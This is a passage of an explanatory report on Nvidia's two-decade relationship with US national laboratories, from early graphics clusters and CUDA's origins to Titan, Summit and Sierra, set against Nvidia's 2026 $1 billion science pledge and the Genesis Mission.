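# Nvidia's work with US national laboratories and its 2026 science pledge

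## What Nvidia claimed in October 2026, and what "partnership" can mean

Nvidia is a California company that designs the chips that run much of the world's AI. On October 8, 2026, at the Science: A New Golden Age summit in Washington, it promised five years of support for US science, which it values at $1 billion. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said this would put "super intelligence" in the hands of American scientists. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (2026). Nvidia also said it had worked with US national laboratories for more than two decades, Constantin reported in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (2026).

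### The laboratories and their computers

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run most of them, according to the American Institute of Physics page *DOE National Laboratories*. DOE's *2024 corporate overview* (2024) traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The government owned the sites and signed flexible contracts with outside organisations to operate them, and with few exceptions DOE still does so. So when a laboratory buys a computer, usually a contractor signs the order and the federal government pays for it.

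DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). These science laboratories include Argonne, near Chicago, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. They have large instruments, such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources, that outside researchers can apply to use, including those with private funding. Outside researchers can apply to use Oak Ridge's supercomputing centre on the same terms. Tourassi (2024), who directed the centre, told Congress that its main machine was "dedicated to open science".

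Three other laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Much of their computing is classified. For example, Mission, one of the new Los Alamos systems that Nvidia (2025) announced, is for classified NNSA work. But the weapons laboratories also do unclassified research and keep machines for it.

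Both groups buy supercomputers because they study things that are hard to experiment on. The United States has not set off a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so the weapons laboratories rely heavily on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The science laboratories simulate the climate, fusion plasmas, new materials and exploding stars. The Office of Science programme that develops and maintains computing and networks for research received $1.016 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and NNSA pays for its own machines from a separate budget.

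### Chips, speed and precision

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores, each good at long chains of steps where every step depends on the last. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers first designed it for video games, where a computer must calculate the colour of millions of dots with the same formula. Much scientific computing also applies one formula many times. A weather simulation, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells and updates each one from the state of its neighbours. Training an AI system suits a GPU even better because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

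For years it was hard to take advantage of this. A scientist who wanted to use a GPU for physics had to set up the problem as a graphics task, storing the numbers as an image, running the calculation as if it were shading, and reading the answer off the resulting picture. CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia introduced in 2006 and 2007, let people write general programs for the chip in something close to an ordinary programming language. CUDA programs run on Nvidia's GPUs, so a laboratory that spends years moving its software to CUDA has to translate it again before it can use another company's chips. Helping a laboratory with that software therefore benefits both the laboratory and Nvidia's sales.

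A supercomputer's speed is measured in arithmetic operations per second. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is 10^18. The usual test is Linpack, which has the machine solve a system of *n* equations with *n* unknowns. This takes roughly (2/3)*n*³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. Ten million equations require about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, which take about 11 minutes at one exaflop and nearly eight days at one petaflop. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their Linpack results twice a year. It covers only machines whose owners submit a result, and computers run faster on a dense system of equations than on most real simulations.

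Linpack runs in double precision, with each number taking up 64 bits and carrying about 16 significant digits. Many physical simulations need this precision because they take millions of small steps, and a rounding error in one step feeds into the next. Most AI work needs much less. A 16-bit number carries about three significant digits, and in the standard 16-bit format 2,048 plus 1 comes out as 2,048. That would ruin a simulation that adds small changes to large quantities, but neural networks usually still work because they depend on the combined effect of a huge number of rough values.

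Low-precision arithmetic needs less circuitry and moves less data, so a GPU can do many times more of it per second. An exaflop figure therefore depends on the precision used. An exascale machine, in the established sense, does at least one exaflop in double precision, whereas a company that advertises an AI system in exaflops is normally counting operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Comparing the two figures directly can make a new machine look hundreds of times faster than an old one, even though the gain for a nuclear weapons simulation is far smaller.

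### The Genesis Mission

Nvidia tied its pledge to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Secretary of Energy carries it out within the Department of Energy (DOE), and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The programme's computing platform is meant to join the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories, so that researchers can train AI models on the data and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and quantum computing, and 270 days to try to show it working on one of them. *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis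 Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, though DOE gave no measure of either. The order set no budget, and when Scientific American published *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, nobody had made public what Nvidia and the other companies listed would contribute. DOE set up a consortium for companies and others in February 2026. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a $293 million funding round for research teams and a White House announcement that counts Nvidia's $1 billion towards the consortium. According to Nvidia, in EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, the programme had started hundreds of projects out of more than 5,000 proposals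 by December 2026.

### Six relations under one word

Companies and laboratories call nearly everything they do together a partnership. These arrangements can differ in who pays, who owns the results, and who decides how to use them. The executive order did not settle these points for the Genesis Mission. It left the Energy Secretary to draw up standard agreements with outside partners and to set policies on who owns, licenses and sells the inventions.

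| Nvidia's relation to the laboratory | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who decides its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller to an early customer | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Chip supplier through a prime contractor | DOE pays the prime contractor, which pays Nvidia | The government, if it buys rather than leases the machine | DOE and the laboratory |
| Paid research contractor | DOE, often with a share from Nvidia | Usually Nvidia, with a licence for the government | Mostly Nvidia, in its later products |
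| Joint developer | Each side covers its own work | Whoever the agreement names; with open software, anyone may use it | Both sides |
| Partner in a shared machine | Companies and DOE both put in resources | Whoever the contract names | Both sides, each for its share of the computing |
| Donor | Nvidia, in cash or in kind | The recipient | The recipient, within the terms of the gift |

An early customer buys a product before anyone has shown that it suits the purpose. One example is a laboratory that fills a computer cluster with gaming cards to visualize its simulation results. The laboratory pays like any other buyer, but it also runs into the faults first, and its feedback can shape the next product.

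Nvidia usually sells the chips for large supercomputers to a prime contractor rather than to the laboratory. The laboratory invites bids for a complete machine, and the winning contractor buys the chips. IBM, for example, sold Oak Ridge the Summit supercomputer with Nvidia GPUs inside. Nvidia's engineers may then spend years helping scientists adapt their programs, which is partly why both sides dislike calling the arrangement a purchase.

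Research contracts fund work on ideas that are not yet products. In 2017 DOE's PathForward programme paid Nvidia and five other companies to work on hardware for exascale machines. The public gets the technology sooner, or in a form better suited to science, and the company can then sell it to anyone.

Joint development looks similar from outside but is funded differently. It usually takes place under a cooperative research and development agreement, which the executive order names. By law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how and accept money from the company, but it cannot pay the company. In November 2026 Nvidia announced plans for quantum computing research with IBM and Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago. That research would count as joint development if each side does part of the work.

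The shared machine is the newest of the six. In *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (Cherney, 2025), a DOE official explains that the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both use the computing power. Solstice, which Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle are to build at Argonne, is Nvidia's main example. The division of computing time matters most in such a deal, because a company that keeps most of the time has in effect put its own data centre on a government site.

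Nextgov's *NVIDIA, NSF join forces with nonprofit to bring AI to scientific research* (2025) describes a project in which Nvidia was a donor. Nvidia gave $77 million, along with its own hardware and software, towards open AI models for scientists. Its partners were the National Science Foundation, a separate federal agency, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, so the gift supported American science but did not go to a national laboratory. A further difficulty with gifts in kind is that someone, often the donor, has to put a price on them.

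Public documents often blur these distinctions. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* uses "partnership" for both the Oracle deal and three further systems that the laboratory is getting through Nvidia, the computer maker HPE and the technology firm World Wide Technology. The University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Argonne as "partnering with NVIDIA to acquire" one of the three, which suggests a purchase. The same confusion appears in announcements about AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) applied the new model to one of two Oak Ridge machines with AMD chips, while the official who spoke to Cherney described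 both as the first of many such partnerships.

Some arrangements are described too vaguely to classify. When Nvidia joined the Genesis Mission, it signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE. Nvidia says the memorandum outlines priorities including manufacturing, robotics, fission, fusion and quantum computing, but its description doesn't mention a sum of money, rules on ownership or how computing time would be split. The word "partner" is also ambiguous when applied to research teams. Wilkinson writes that large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for the $293 million round. Nvidia says it collaborates on several of the awards announced in October 2026, which could mean anything from writing software together to lending its name and some computing time.

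### The claim as an argument

Nvidia mentioned two decades of work in the same announcement as its new pledge, which invites readers to see the pledge as the latest stage of that work. It had done much the same when it joined the Genesis Mission, under the heading "Building on Supercomputing Collaborations". Nvidia has never presented its history as an argument, but the implied argument needs four premises.

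1. The work is more than twenty years old. Counting back from the announcement, it must have begun before October 2006, which is before scientists had CUDA. Whatever the laboratories and Nvidia were doing then, it concerned graphics, or early attempts to make graphics chips calculate.

2. It has continued throughout. A purchase in 2005 and another in 2025 would not make two decades of work. The years to look at are those in which DOE chose other companies' chips for its largest machines.

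3. It was more than buying and selling. Money from DOE for research, software that both sides wrote, and machines that both sides paid for would all count in favour. Sales through a prime contractor would not count without something further. Gaudioso (2024), of Sandia, told Congress that the DOE laboratories had sped up computing innovation by collaborating with universities and the private sector, which supports the general pattern and leaves open how far Nvidia fits it.

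4. The new commitments extend it. For this the pledge has to reach the laboratories, or at least carry on the kind of work that Nvidia did with them. Constantin lists university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government as its three uses, while Lilly adds laboratory infrastructure.

Some of these premises could be true and others false. Nvidia could have a record going back to 2004 that consists almost entirely of sales, or it could have done extensive joint research that has little to do with where the $1 billion goes. The evidence for each premise follows, starting with the years when the laboratories knew Nvidia as a maker of graphics cards.

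## The laboratories as early customers and funders, before 2012

The dates support Nvidia's claim of more than two decades of work with the laboratories. In 2004 Nvidia gave hardware and technical help to a Los Alamos project that ran calculations on graphics chips, and by March 2005 Sandia had installed more than 260 of the company's professional graphics cards. But the relationship in those years was fairly limited. Nvidia sold cards, worked on drivers and made small donations, while DOE paid for much of the software that made the cards useful to scientists.

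### Graphics cards for looking at simulations

The weapons laboratories first wanted graphics cards because their simulations produced more data than anyone could look at. Around 2000, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used dedicated servers with expensive graphics hardware and several terabytes of disk to send pictures to scientists' offices and to a wall lit by 15 projectors. Sandia had similar machines from Silicon Graphics, then the leading maker of graphics computers.

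Clusters of ordinary PCs with commercial graphics cards replaced these servers. Each PC drew a share of the triangles that made up a surface and recorded how far away each dot was. The PCs then compared their pictures and kept the nearest dot at every position. This worked well as long as the network could move the pictures quickly. In July 2001 Sandia had 64 computers filling a wall of 16 screens with 20 million dots, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Data rendered into art in seconds* (2001). Livermore, Stanford and Princeton had smaller clusters, and DOE's weapons simulation programme funded all of them. *Application of interactive parallel visualization for commodity-based clusters using visualization APIs* (Tomov, Bennett and colleagues, 2002) described a similar low-cost system at Brookhaven, a science laboratory on Long Island.

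DOE also paid for the software. It supported a cluster of 32 PCs at the Stanford University Graphics Lab, where researchers worked on spreading graphics across many machines. In September 2001 the three weapons laboratories hired the services arm of VA Linux, a software and computer company, to extend Chromium, an open-source program that used many PCs to draw one picture. Randall F. (2001) announced the contract to Chromium's developers and said it would run for 14 months. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Chromium*, consumer graphics cards, together with faster processors and networks, made such graphics clusters possible.

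It is harder to say when Nvidia's cards arrived. In *Red Storm Data Analysis and Visualization Environment*, Pavlakos and White list Sandia's graphics clusters as of about 2005. The oldest, Wilson, had 64 nodes (separate computers) and was about five years old. Feynman had 128 graphics nodes and was three years old. Pavlakos and White don't say who made the cards in either cluster, so these entries don't show when the relationship with Nvidia began. They list Nvidia cards in the newest hardware, which had 264 nodes with the Quadro FX 3400, a professional model.

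Sandia, Nvidia and the software company Kitware tested 128 of those nodes on a surface of 473 million triangles, taken from a Livermore simulation of two fluids mixing after a shock wave. Kitware's *Sandia National Labs Achieves Breakthrough Performance Using NVIDIA(R) Technology For Scientific Visualization* (2005) reports a speed of 1.5 billion triangles per second, or three to four pictures per second. Pavlakos and White recall that a single Silicon Graphics unit needed six to ten minutes per picture about five years earlier. That makes the new system at least a thousand times faster, but it used 128 cards, so the gain per graphics unit was closer to tenfold. In November 2005 Sandia reached 8 billion triangles per second. ParaView, the project behind the display software, credits that result to Sandia, Nvidia and Kitware.

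Pavlakos and White's list of partners from the previous "half-dozen years or so" is the best evidence that the relationship went beyond buying cards and issuing a joint press release. The list includes Nvidia for developing and optimizing its graphics drivers for Linux, the operating system these clusters used. A driver is the software through which an operating system controls a card, and a poor one can waste most of the card's speed. This engineering work served the laboratories, although it also helped Nvidia sell cards to other Linux users. Pavlakos and White don't say when the work began or who paid for it, so it could have been joint development or a paid contract.

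### How Scout turned a picture into a calculation

Displaying results on a graphics chip led fairly naturally to calculating on it. A scientist looking at an ocean simulation may want to see only the water that is more than 2.5 degrees warmer than usual, which requires subtracting the usual temperature from the simulated one at every point. At Los Alamos, McCormick, Inman and colleagues worked with researchers at the University of Utah to build a small programming language that did this arithmetic on the graphics card (*Scout*, 2004).

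CUDA did not exist yet, so Scout had to disguise each calculation as a drawing. For a flat grid of data it worked roughly like this:

1. Scout stores the data as a texture, which in a game would be an image pasted onto a surface. Each point in a texture can hold up to four numbers, normally for red, green, blue and transparency. Here they might hold a temperature, or the three components of a velocity.
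2. The scientist writes a formula, and Scout's compiler turns it into a fragment program, the short program that a graphics chip runs to decide the colour of each dot.
3. Scout tells the chip to draw a rectangle with the same dimensions as the grid, so that each dot matches one data point.
4. The chip runs the fragment program for many dots at once. Each run looks up its own data in the textures, evaluates the formula and writes out a result as a colour.

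In Scout, the colours were usually the final result, because the scientist wanted a picture. Other researchers read the colours back as numbers, or used the finished image as the texture for another round of drawing, which let them build long calculations.

Running scientific calculations as graphics operations was awkward. Standard textures held values between 0 and 1, so Scout often had to rescale the data and then convert it back. A fragment program could contain only a limited number of instructions and could write only to its own pixel. Most cards had no more than 256 MB of memory, so McCormick and colleagues had to shrink a supernova simulation from 320 points on each side to 256 before they could work with two of its variables.

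They used that simulation to time an Nvidia Quadro FX 3400 against a 3 GHz Intel Xeon processor. One test calculated a measure of entropy, *e* = *p*/*ρ*^(4/3), from the pressure *p* and density *ρ* at each of nearly 17 million points.

| Calculation | Xeon, ordinary compiler | Xeon, Intel's compiler | Quadro FX 3400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.3 s | 0.42 s | 0.12 s |
| Speed of the gas | 0.27 s | 0.19 s | 0.10 s |
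| Sideways (tangential) velocity | 0.62 s | 0.40 s | 0.17 s |

The entropy calculation ran 27.5 times faster on the GPU than on the Xeon with the ordinary compiler, but only 3.5 times faster than with Intel's compiler, which used instructions that handle several numbers at once. These figures leave out the time needed to move the velocity field onto the GPU, which was about a second, far longer than any of the GPU calculations. A scientist who wanted one answer would therefore have been better off using the Xeon, but one who explored the same data for an hour would have gained a lot from the GPU.

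DOE's Office of Science sponsored the work. McCormick and colleagues also thank Nick Triantos of Nvidia and Mark Segal of ATI, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics, for technical help and donated hardware. Nvidia was therefore a donor to a national laboratory in 2004, though on a very small scale.

### Brook, and what it passed on to CUDA

Scout suited people who wanted images, but Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted to hide the graphics from programmers entirely. He and his colleagues designed Brook, an extension of the C programming language, around *streams* and *kernels*. A stream is a collection of data elements that the computer can process in parallel, and a kernel is a function that it applies to every element.

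In *Stream Programming Environments*, Hanrahan (2004) illustrates this with the addition of two lists of 100 numbers. In ordinary C, the programmer writes a loop that adds the first pair, then the second, and so on. In Brook, the programmer writes the addition once, as a kernel, and gives it the two lists as streams. The program doesn't specify an order, so the chip can do many of the additions at the same time. Brook's compiler and supporting software handled the textures and drawing commands. Hanrahan, who was Buck's supervisor, reported that Brook was downloaded more than 6,300 times in the eight months after its release in December 2003.

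In *Brook for GPUs*, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) tested Brook on five applications, including image segmentation and ray tracing. The Brook versions ran up to seven times faster than versions for an ordinary processor, and came close to the speed of GPU code that experts had written by hand. The second result was arguably more important, since few scientists were going to learn to write such code.

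Graphics chips did less well when Hanrahan's group used them to multiply large matrices. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra took 0.232 seconds, compared with 0.289 for a Pentium 4 and 0.713 for the older GeForce 5900 Ultra. The 6800 used only 17% of its arithmetic capacity because it spent most of its time waiting for data. It was already fetching numbers from its cache, a small store of fast memory on the chip, at about 91% of the maximum rate. Hanrahan blamed the hardware's design rather than the programming model, so only a chip company could fix the problem.

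Buck had already worked at Nvidia as a systems engineer from November 2000 to September 2001 and held an Nvidia research fellowship, according to his résumé, *Ian Andrew Buck*. His publications page, *Stream Computing on Graphics Hardware*, lists an invited talk at Livermore on August 30, 2002, about programmable graphics hardware. After his doctorate he returned to Nvidia and managed the software for GPU computing, including CUDA. CUDA kept Brook's idea of a kernel, and Nvidia changed the chips so that a program could write to any memory location.

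DOE has a modest claim to a part in this. Hanrahan's talk lists six funders: DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency), DOE, ATI, IBM, Nvidia and Sony. It gives no amounts, and it covers other work besides Brook, including the design of a supercomputer. DOE also supported Mike Houston, one of Brook's developers, who moved to AMD (which bought ATI in 2006) rather than Nvidia. *GPU Computing*, a survey that John Owens of the University of California, Davis, wrote with Houston, other colleagues and Nvidia staff, acknowledges support for Owens from DOE and Los Alamos. Owens had worked on splitting long GPU programs into steps short enough for the hardware, a method the Scout team was adopting in 2004. It seems fairest to call CUDA a commercial product that drew on public research. DOE and its laboratories helped pay for the research, and Nvidia paid to turn it into something scientists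 could rely on.

### The first clusters after CUDA

Argonne's Eureka, installed in 2008, was the first large Nvidia system at a laboratory after CUDA. It had about 200 Quadro GPUs and was still used mainly to turn the output of the laboratory's main supercomputer into images. Dirac, which the computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory set up around 2010, was a testbed for calculation. It had 50 nodes, most with a single GPU from Tesla, Nvidia's line for computing rather than display. Livermore's Edge, from about the same time, had roughly 200 nodes with two Tesla GPUs each.

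Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia, usually called Jefferson Lab, bought several hundred GPUs in 2009 and 2010 with money from the 2009 economic stimulus act. It used the GPUs, many of them gaming cards, for production physics.

Jefferson Lab studies how quarks, held together by gluons, form protons and neutrons. The theory of this force, quantum chromodynamics, is too hard to solve with pen and paper at the energies that matter inside a proton. Physicists therefore replace space and time with a four-dimensional grid. At each grid point they store 12 complex numbers for the quark field, and on each link between neighbouring points a 3 × 3 matrix of complex numbers for the gluon field. To find out how a quark travels through a given gluon field, they solve

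*Mx* = *b*,

where *b* describes where the quark starts, *x* is the unknown quark field, and *M* is a huge matrix built from the gluon field. A grid with 32 points in each direction of space and 256 in time has about 8.4 million points, so *x* contains about 100 million complex numbers. *M* is almost entirely zeros, because each point interacts only with its eight nearest neighbours. The computer starts with a guess for *x*, multiplies it by *M*, compares the result with *b*, improves the guess, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Physicists then do the whole thing again for many starting points and many gluon fields.

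Nearly all the time goes into multiplying by *M*, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of that step, as it did with Hanrahan's matrices. In the simplest version of the theory on a grid, each point takes 1,320 arithmetic operations, and in single precision (32-bit numbers) the chip has to move 1,440 bytes to do them. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, could move about 142 GB per second. That allows at most 130 billion operations per second on this problem, although the card's arithmetic units could do over 900 billion.

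Gaming cards therefore made sense. They had fast memory because games need it, and they cost a fraction of the price of the professional models. They were weak at double precision and had no protection against random memory errors, which would rule them out for many simulations. The lack of error protection mattered less here, because anyone can check a finished solution by multiplying it by *M* and comparing the result with *b*.

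A group centred on Boston University found a way around the weakness in double precision with QUDA, a software library it began in 2008 using CUDA. Michael Clark, Ronald Babich and their colleagues reduced the amount of data in two ways. The gluon matrices have a special mathematical form, so QUDA stores two of the three rows and recalculates the third when needed. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time because memory access limits the chip's speed. QUDA can also store numbers in 16 bits, with a shared scale factor for each grid point. On the GTX 280, the multiplication ran at 40 billion operations per second in double precision, 135 billion in single precision and 212 billion with 16-bit storage.

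A solution built only from 16-bit numbers would be too rough to use, so QUDA mixes the precisions:

1. It calculates the remaining error, *r* = *b* − *Mx*, in double precision.
2. It works on a correction *e*, such that *Me* ≈ *r*, in low precision. This takes most of the iterations.
3. Once the error appears to have shrunk by a set factor, it adds *e* to *x* in double precision and recalculates *r* from scratch.
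4. It repeats the low-precision work until the true error is small enough.

Rounding limits the accuracy of each correction, but the next correction removes most of the remaining error. If each round gets *e* right to three digits, four rounds give about twelve digits. Older methods of this kind restarted the search for a solution after every correction and lost the information gathered about *M*. QUDA keeps the search direction, so it needs fewer iterations.

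The complete solver reached more than 100 billion operations per second on one card, with a final answer accurate to double precision. The GTX 280 went on sale at $649, or about $6.50 for each billion operations per second. That somewhat understates the system's cost because it leaves out the computer around the card, the network and the electricity, though Jefferson Lab could spread some of those costs by putting several cards in one machine.

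The main obstacle was that a card with 1 or 2 GB of memory could not hold a large grid. In 2010, Babich, Clark and Bálint Joó of Jefferson Lab therefore split the problem across several GPUs, reaching more than 4 trillion operations per second on 32 of them. In 2011, they and others used up to 256 GPUs on Livermore's Edge cluster.

Jefferson Lab seems to have been an early Nvidia customer in these years, and its joint work was mostly with university physicists. DOE paid for the cards, and the physicists wrote QUDA, the library that made the cards worth buying. Nvidia got evidence that its cheapest products could do serious science. It later hired both Clark and Babich, which made QUDA more fully a joint project.

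Nvidia and a DOE laboratory joined the same research contract before 2012, but the Defense Department paid for it. In August 2010 DARPA awarded $25 million over four years to an Nvidia-led team that included Oak Ridge, six universities and the supercomputer maker Cray. NVIDIA (2010) described the aim as GPU technology for exascale machines, a thousand times more powerful than the fastest computers of the day. Cray and Oak Ridge were soon building Titan, a less powerful supercomputer that used Nvidia's chips.

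## Nvidia as chip supplier: Titan, Summit, Sierra and their successors

Nvidia's GPUs did most of the arithmetic in Titan, Summit and Sierra, three of the fastest machines that DOE bought in the 2010s. Nvidia sold the GPUs to Cray, which sold Titan to Oak Ridge, and to IBM, which sold Summit to Oak Ridge and Sierra to Livermore. The orders alone are therefore weak evidence of a partnership between Nvidia and the laboratories, and what they did alongside the orders matters more.

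### How a laboratory buys a supercomputer

A large purchase starts years before anyone chooses a chip. The DOE office that will pay for the machine first approves a *mission need*, a statement of the work that existing computers can't do. The laboratory then publishes a request for proposals that specifies the memory it wants, a limit on electricity, and a set of benchmark programs, often cut-down versions of the laboratory's own simulations. Bidders have to predict how fast their machine would run these programs, because the machine usually hasn't been built yet and sometimes its chips don't exist either.

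The winning bidder becomes the prime contractor. It signs a contract with the organisation that runs the laboratory to deliver a working machine, and buys whatever it doesn't make. If the GPUs arrive late or run slowly, the prime contractor is accountable to the laboratory.

The laboratory holds back at least part of the money until the machine passes its acceptance tests. Staff check that the hardware and software work, that the benchmark programs reach the promised speeds, and that the machine can run a normal mix of jobs for days or weeks without failing too often. Passing can take months. Titan led the TOP500 in November 2012, but Oak Ridge didn't accept it until the following June, after repairs to connectors on its circuit boards.

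Nvidia is a subcontractor, but it is more involved than an ordinary one. The bid depends on Nvidia's forecasts for a future GPU, and the laboratory's scientists need its help to use the GPU well.

The contract price also covers processors, memory, storage, the network, cabinets, cooling, installation and the prime contractor's margin. Nvidia's share is therefore hard to estimate from reports that a laboratory has signed a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars for an "Nvidia supercomputer".

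### Titan and the limits on power

Around 2010 Oak Ridge's main problem was electricity. Its largest machine, Jaguar, used only ordinary processors, reached 1.76 petaflops on Linpack and drew about 7 megawatts. Oak Ridge wanted ten times the speed, and ten Jaguars would have drawn 70 megawatts. At $1 million per megawatt per year, a common planning figure, electricity would have cost more than the new computer within a couple of years.

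Waiting for faster processors no longer helped much. The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is the capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock rate. For decades engineers made transistors smaller, lowered the voltage, and used the saving to raise the clock rate. Around 2005 they ran out of room to lower the voltage, because transistors leak too much current when it is very low. After that, a faster clock meant a hotter chip.

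The remaining option was to do more arithmetic in each clock cycle and use less energy on everything else. An ordinary processor core uses much of its energy fetching instructions, predicting which will come next and reordering them. A GPU fetches an instruction once and applies it to 32 sets of numbers, at a lower clock rate.

Each of Titan's 18,688 nodes had one 16-core AMD Opteron processor and one Nvidia Tesla K20X. The Opteron could do at most 0.14 trillion double-precision operations per second and was rated at 115 watts. The K20X could do 1.31 trillion at 235 watts, about four and a half times as many per watt. To match Titan's peak of 27.1 petaflops with Opterons alone, Oak Ridge would have needed about 192,000 of them, drawing 22 megawatts before counting memory and the network. Titan drew 8.2 megawatts on the Linpack benchmark.

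This explains why Oak Ridge gave up on ordinary processors, but it doesn't fully explain why it chose Nvidia. Livermore's Sequoia, which IBM built with more than 1.5 million simple, slow cores and no GPUs, reached 16.3 petaflops on 7.9 megawatts in the same year, making it almost exactly as efficient as Titan. One practical difference was that Cray could turn Jaguar into Titan by keeping its 200 cabinets and replacing the boards inside. The other difference was probably commercial, since gamers and other customers were paying for GPU development, whereas few organisations besides large research centres bought machines like Sequoia. IBM later ended that line.

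GPUs made programming harder. The K20X could read its own memory at 250 GB per second, but data moved between it and the Opteron at no more than 8 GB per second. A program that kept sending data back and forth could run slower than one that used only the Opteron. Scientists had to reorganise their code to keep data on the GPU as long as possible, and Oak Ridge, Cray and Nvidia assigned staff to help them.

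Titan took first place on the TOP500 in November 2012 with 17.59 petaflops. China's Tianhe-2 overtook it seven months later. Titan stayed in the top ten until November 2018, and Oak Ridge retired it in the summer of 2019, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023).

### How long Titan's GPUs lasted

In 2012, nobody knew how well thousands of GPUs would hold up under years of constant use. Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues examined Titan's early record in *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer* and described the understanding of GPU reliability as still "nascent". *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) drew on over 100,000 GPU-years of operation, from about six years of productive use.

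Their raw material was the routine record-keeping of a large computing centre. Regular inventories listed the serial number and position of every GPU, and event logs recorded failures. Together these gave each GPU a starting date, a location, and either a date of failure or a last date on which it was still working. Two kinds of failure mattered most:

- A *double-bit error* is a fault in memory. The GPU's error protection can repair a single wrong bit in a stored number, but if two are wrong it can only detect the damage, and the calculation has to stop.
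- An *off-the-bus* failure is a loss of contact. The node's main processor can no longer reach the GPU at all.

It would be misleading to average the lifetimes of the GPUs that failed, because most never did. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for the same reason, also counts the time that the survivors contributed. Suppose 100 GPUs start work. Five fail at the end of the first year, and staff then remove ten healthy ones for other reasons. Five of the remaining 85 fail at the end of the second year. The standard estimate (the Kaplan–Meier method) multiplies the proportions that survived each failure date:

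(1 − 5/100) × (1 − 5/85) ≈ 0.894.

A GPU therefore has about an 89% chance of lasting two years. Dividing the ten failures by the original 100 would put survival at 90%, which is slightly too high because it counts the ten removed GPUs as surviving the second year. The difference grows as staff remove more GPUs, and Oak Ridge replaced many.

*SSH-Net* (2026) gives failure numbers from a later, cleaned version of the Titan data, which covers 19,319 GPUs, more than the machine held at any one time. Counting only each GPU's first failure, 3,093 had double-bit errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the host ("off the bus" failures), together 22% of the GPUs. The analysis leaves out later failures because the first one can trigger them.

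Both kinds of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the GPU's circuit board and often led Oak Ridge to replace the GPU. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the failure times of the two kinds were highly correlated, as one would expect if they had a common cause.

Ostrouchov and colleagues also found that reliability depended on how well heat could escape. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) describes Titan's layout as 200 cabinets in an 8 × 25 grid, each with three stacked cages, eight slots per cage and four nodes per slot. GPUs in the top cages were less likely to survive than those in the bottom cages. Cooling air flowed upwards, so the top cage received air that the other two had already warmed. Survival also varied across the room.

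This evidence is observational, since nobody assigned GPUs to hot and cool positions at random, and some positions may also have had heavier workloads. The two explanations are compatible, because weak resistors could have caused the failures and heat could have affected how soon they happened.

Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework, two on their mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Oak Ridge acted as an early customer, running the GPUs at a scale few others could and finding out what broke. It also published the data and code, which Nvidia's competitors could learn from too. This went beyond an ordinary sale, but "joint development" would be too strong a term, because Oak Ridge was studying a finished product.

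### Summit and Sierra

In November 2014 Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz announced $325 million for two machines, one at Oak Ridge and one at Livermore. The two laboratories and Argonne had begun working together earlier that year to simplify the purchase and reduce costs, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $425MM for Next-Gen Supercomputing Technologies* (2014). The other $100 million in the headline was for research contracts.

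IBM was the prime contractor, though descriptions of the deal didn't always make this clear. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore signs contract with IBM* names only IBM in its title, then describes the laboratories as working with IBM, Nvidia and the network company Mellanox. TOP500 (2021) credits Sierra to all three companies and Summit to IBM alone, although both came from the same purchase, so its credits don't reliably show who held the contract.

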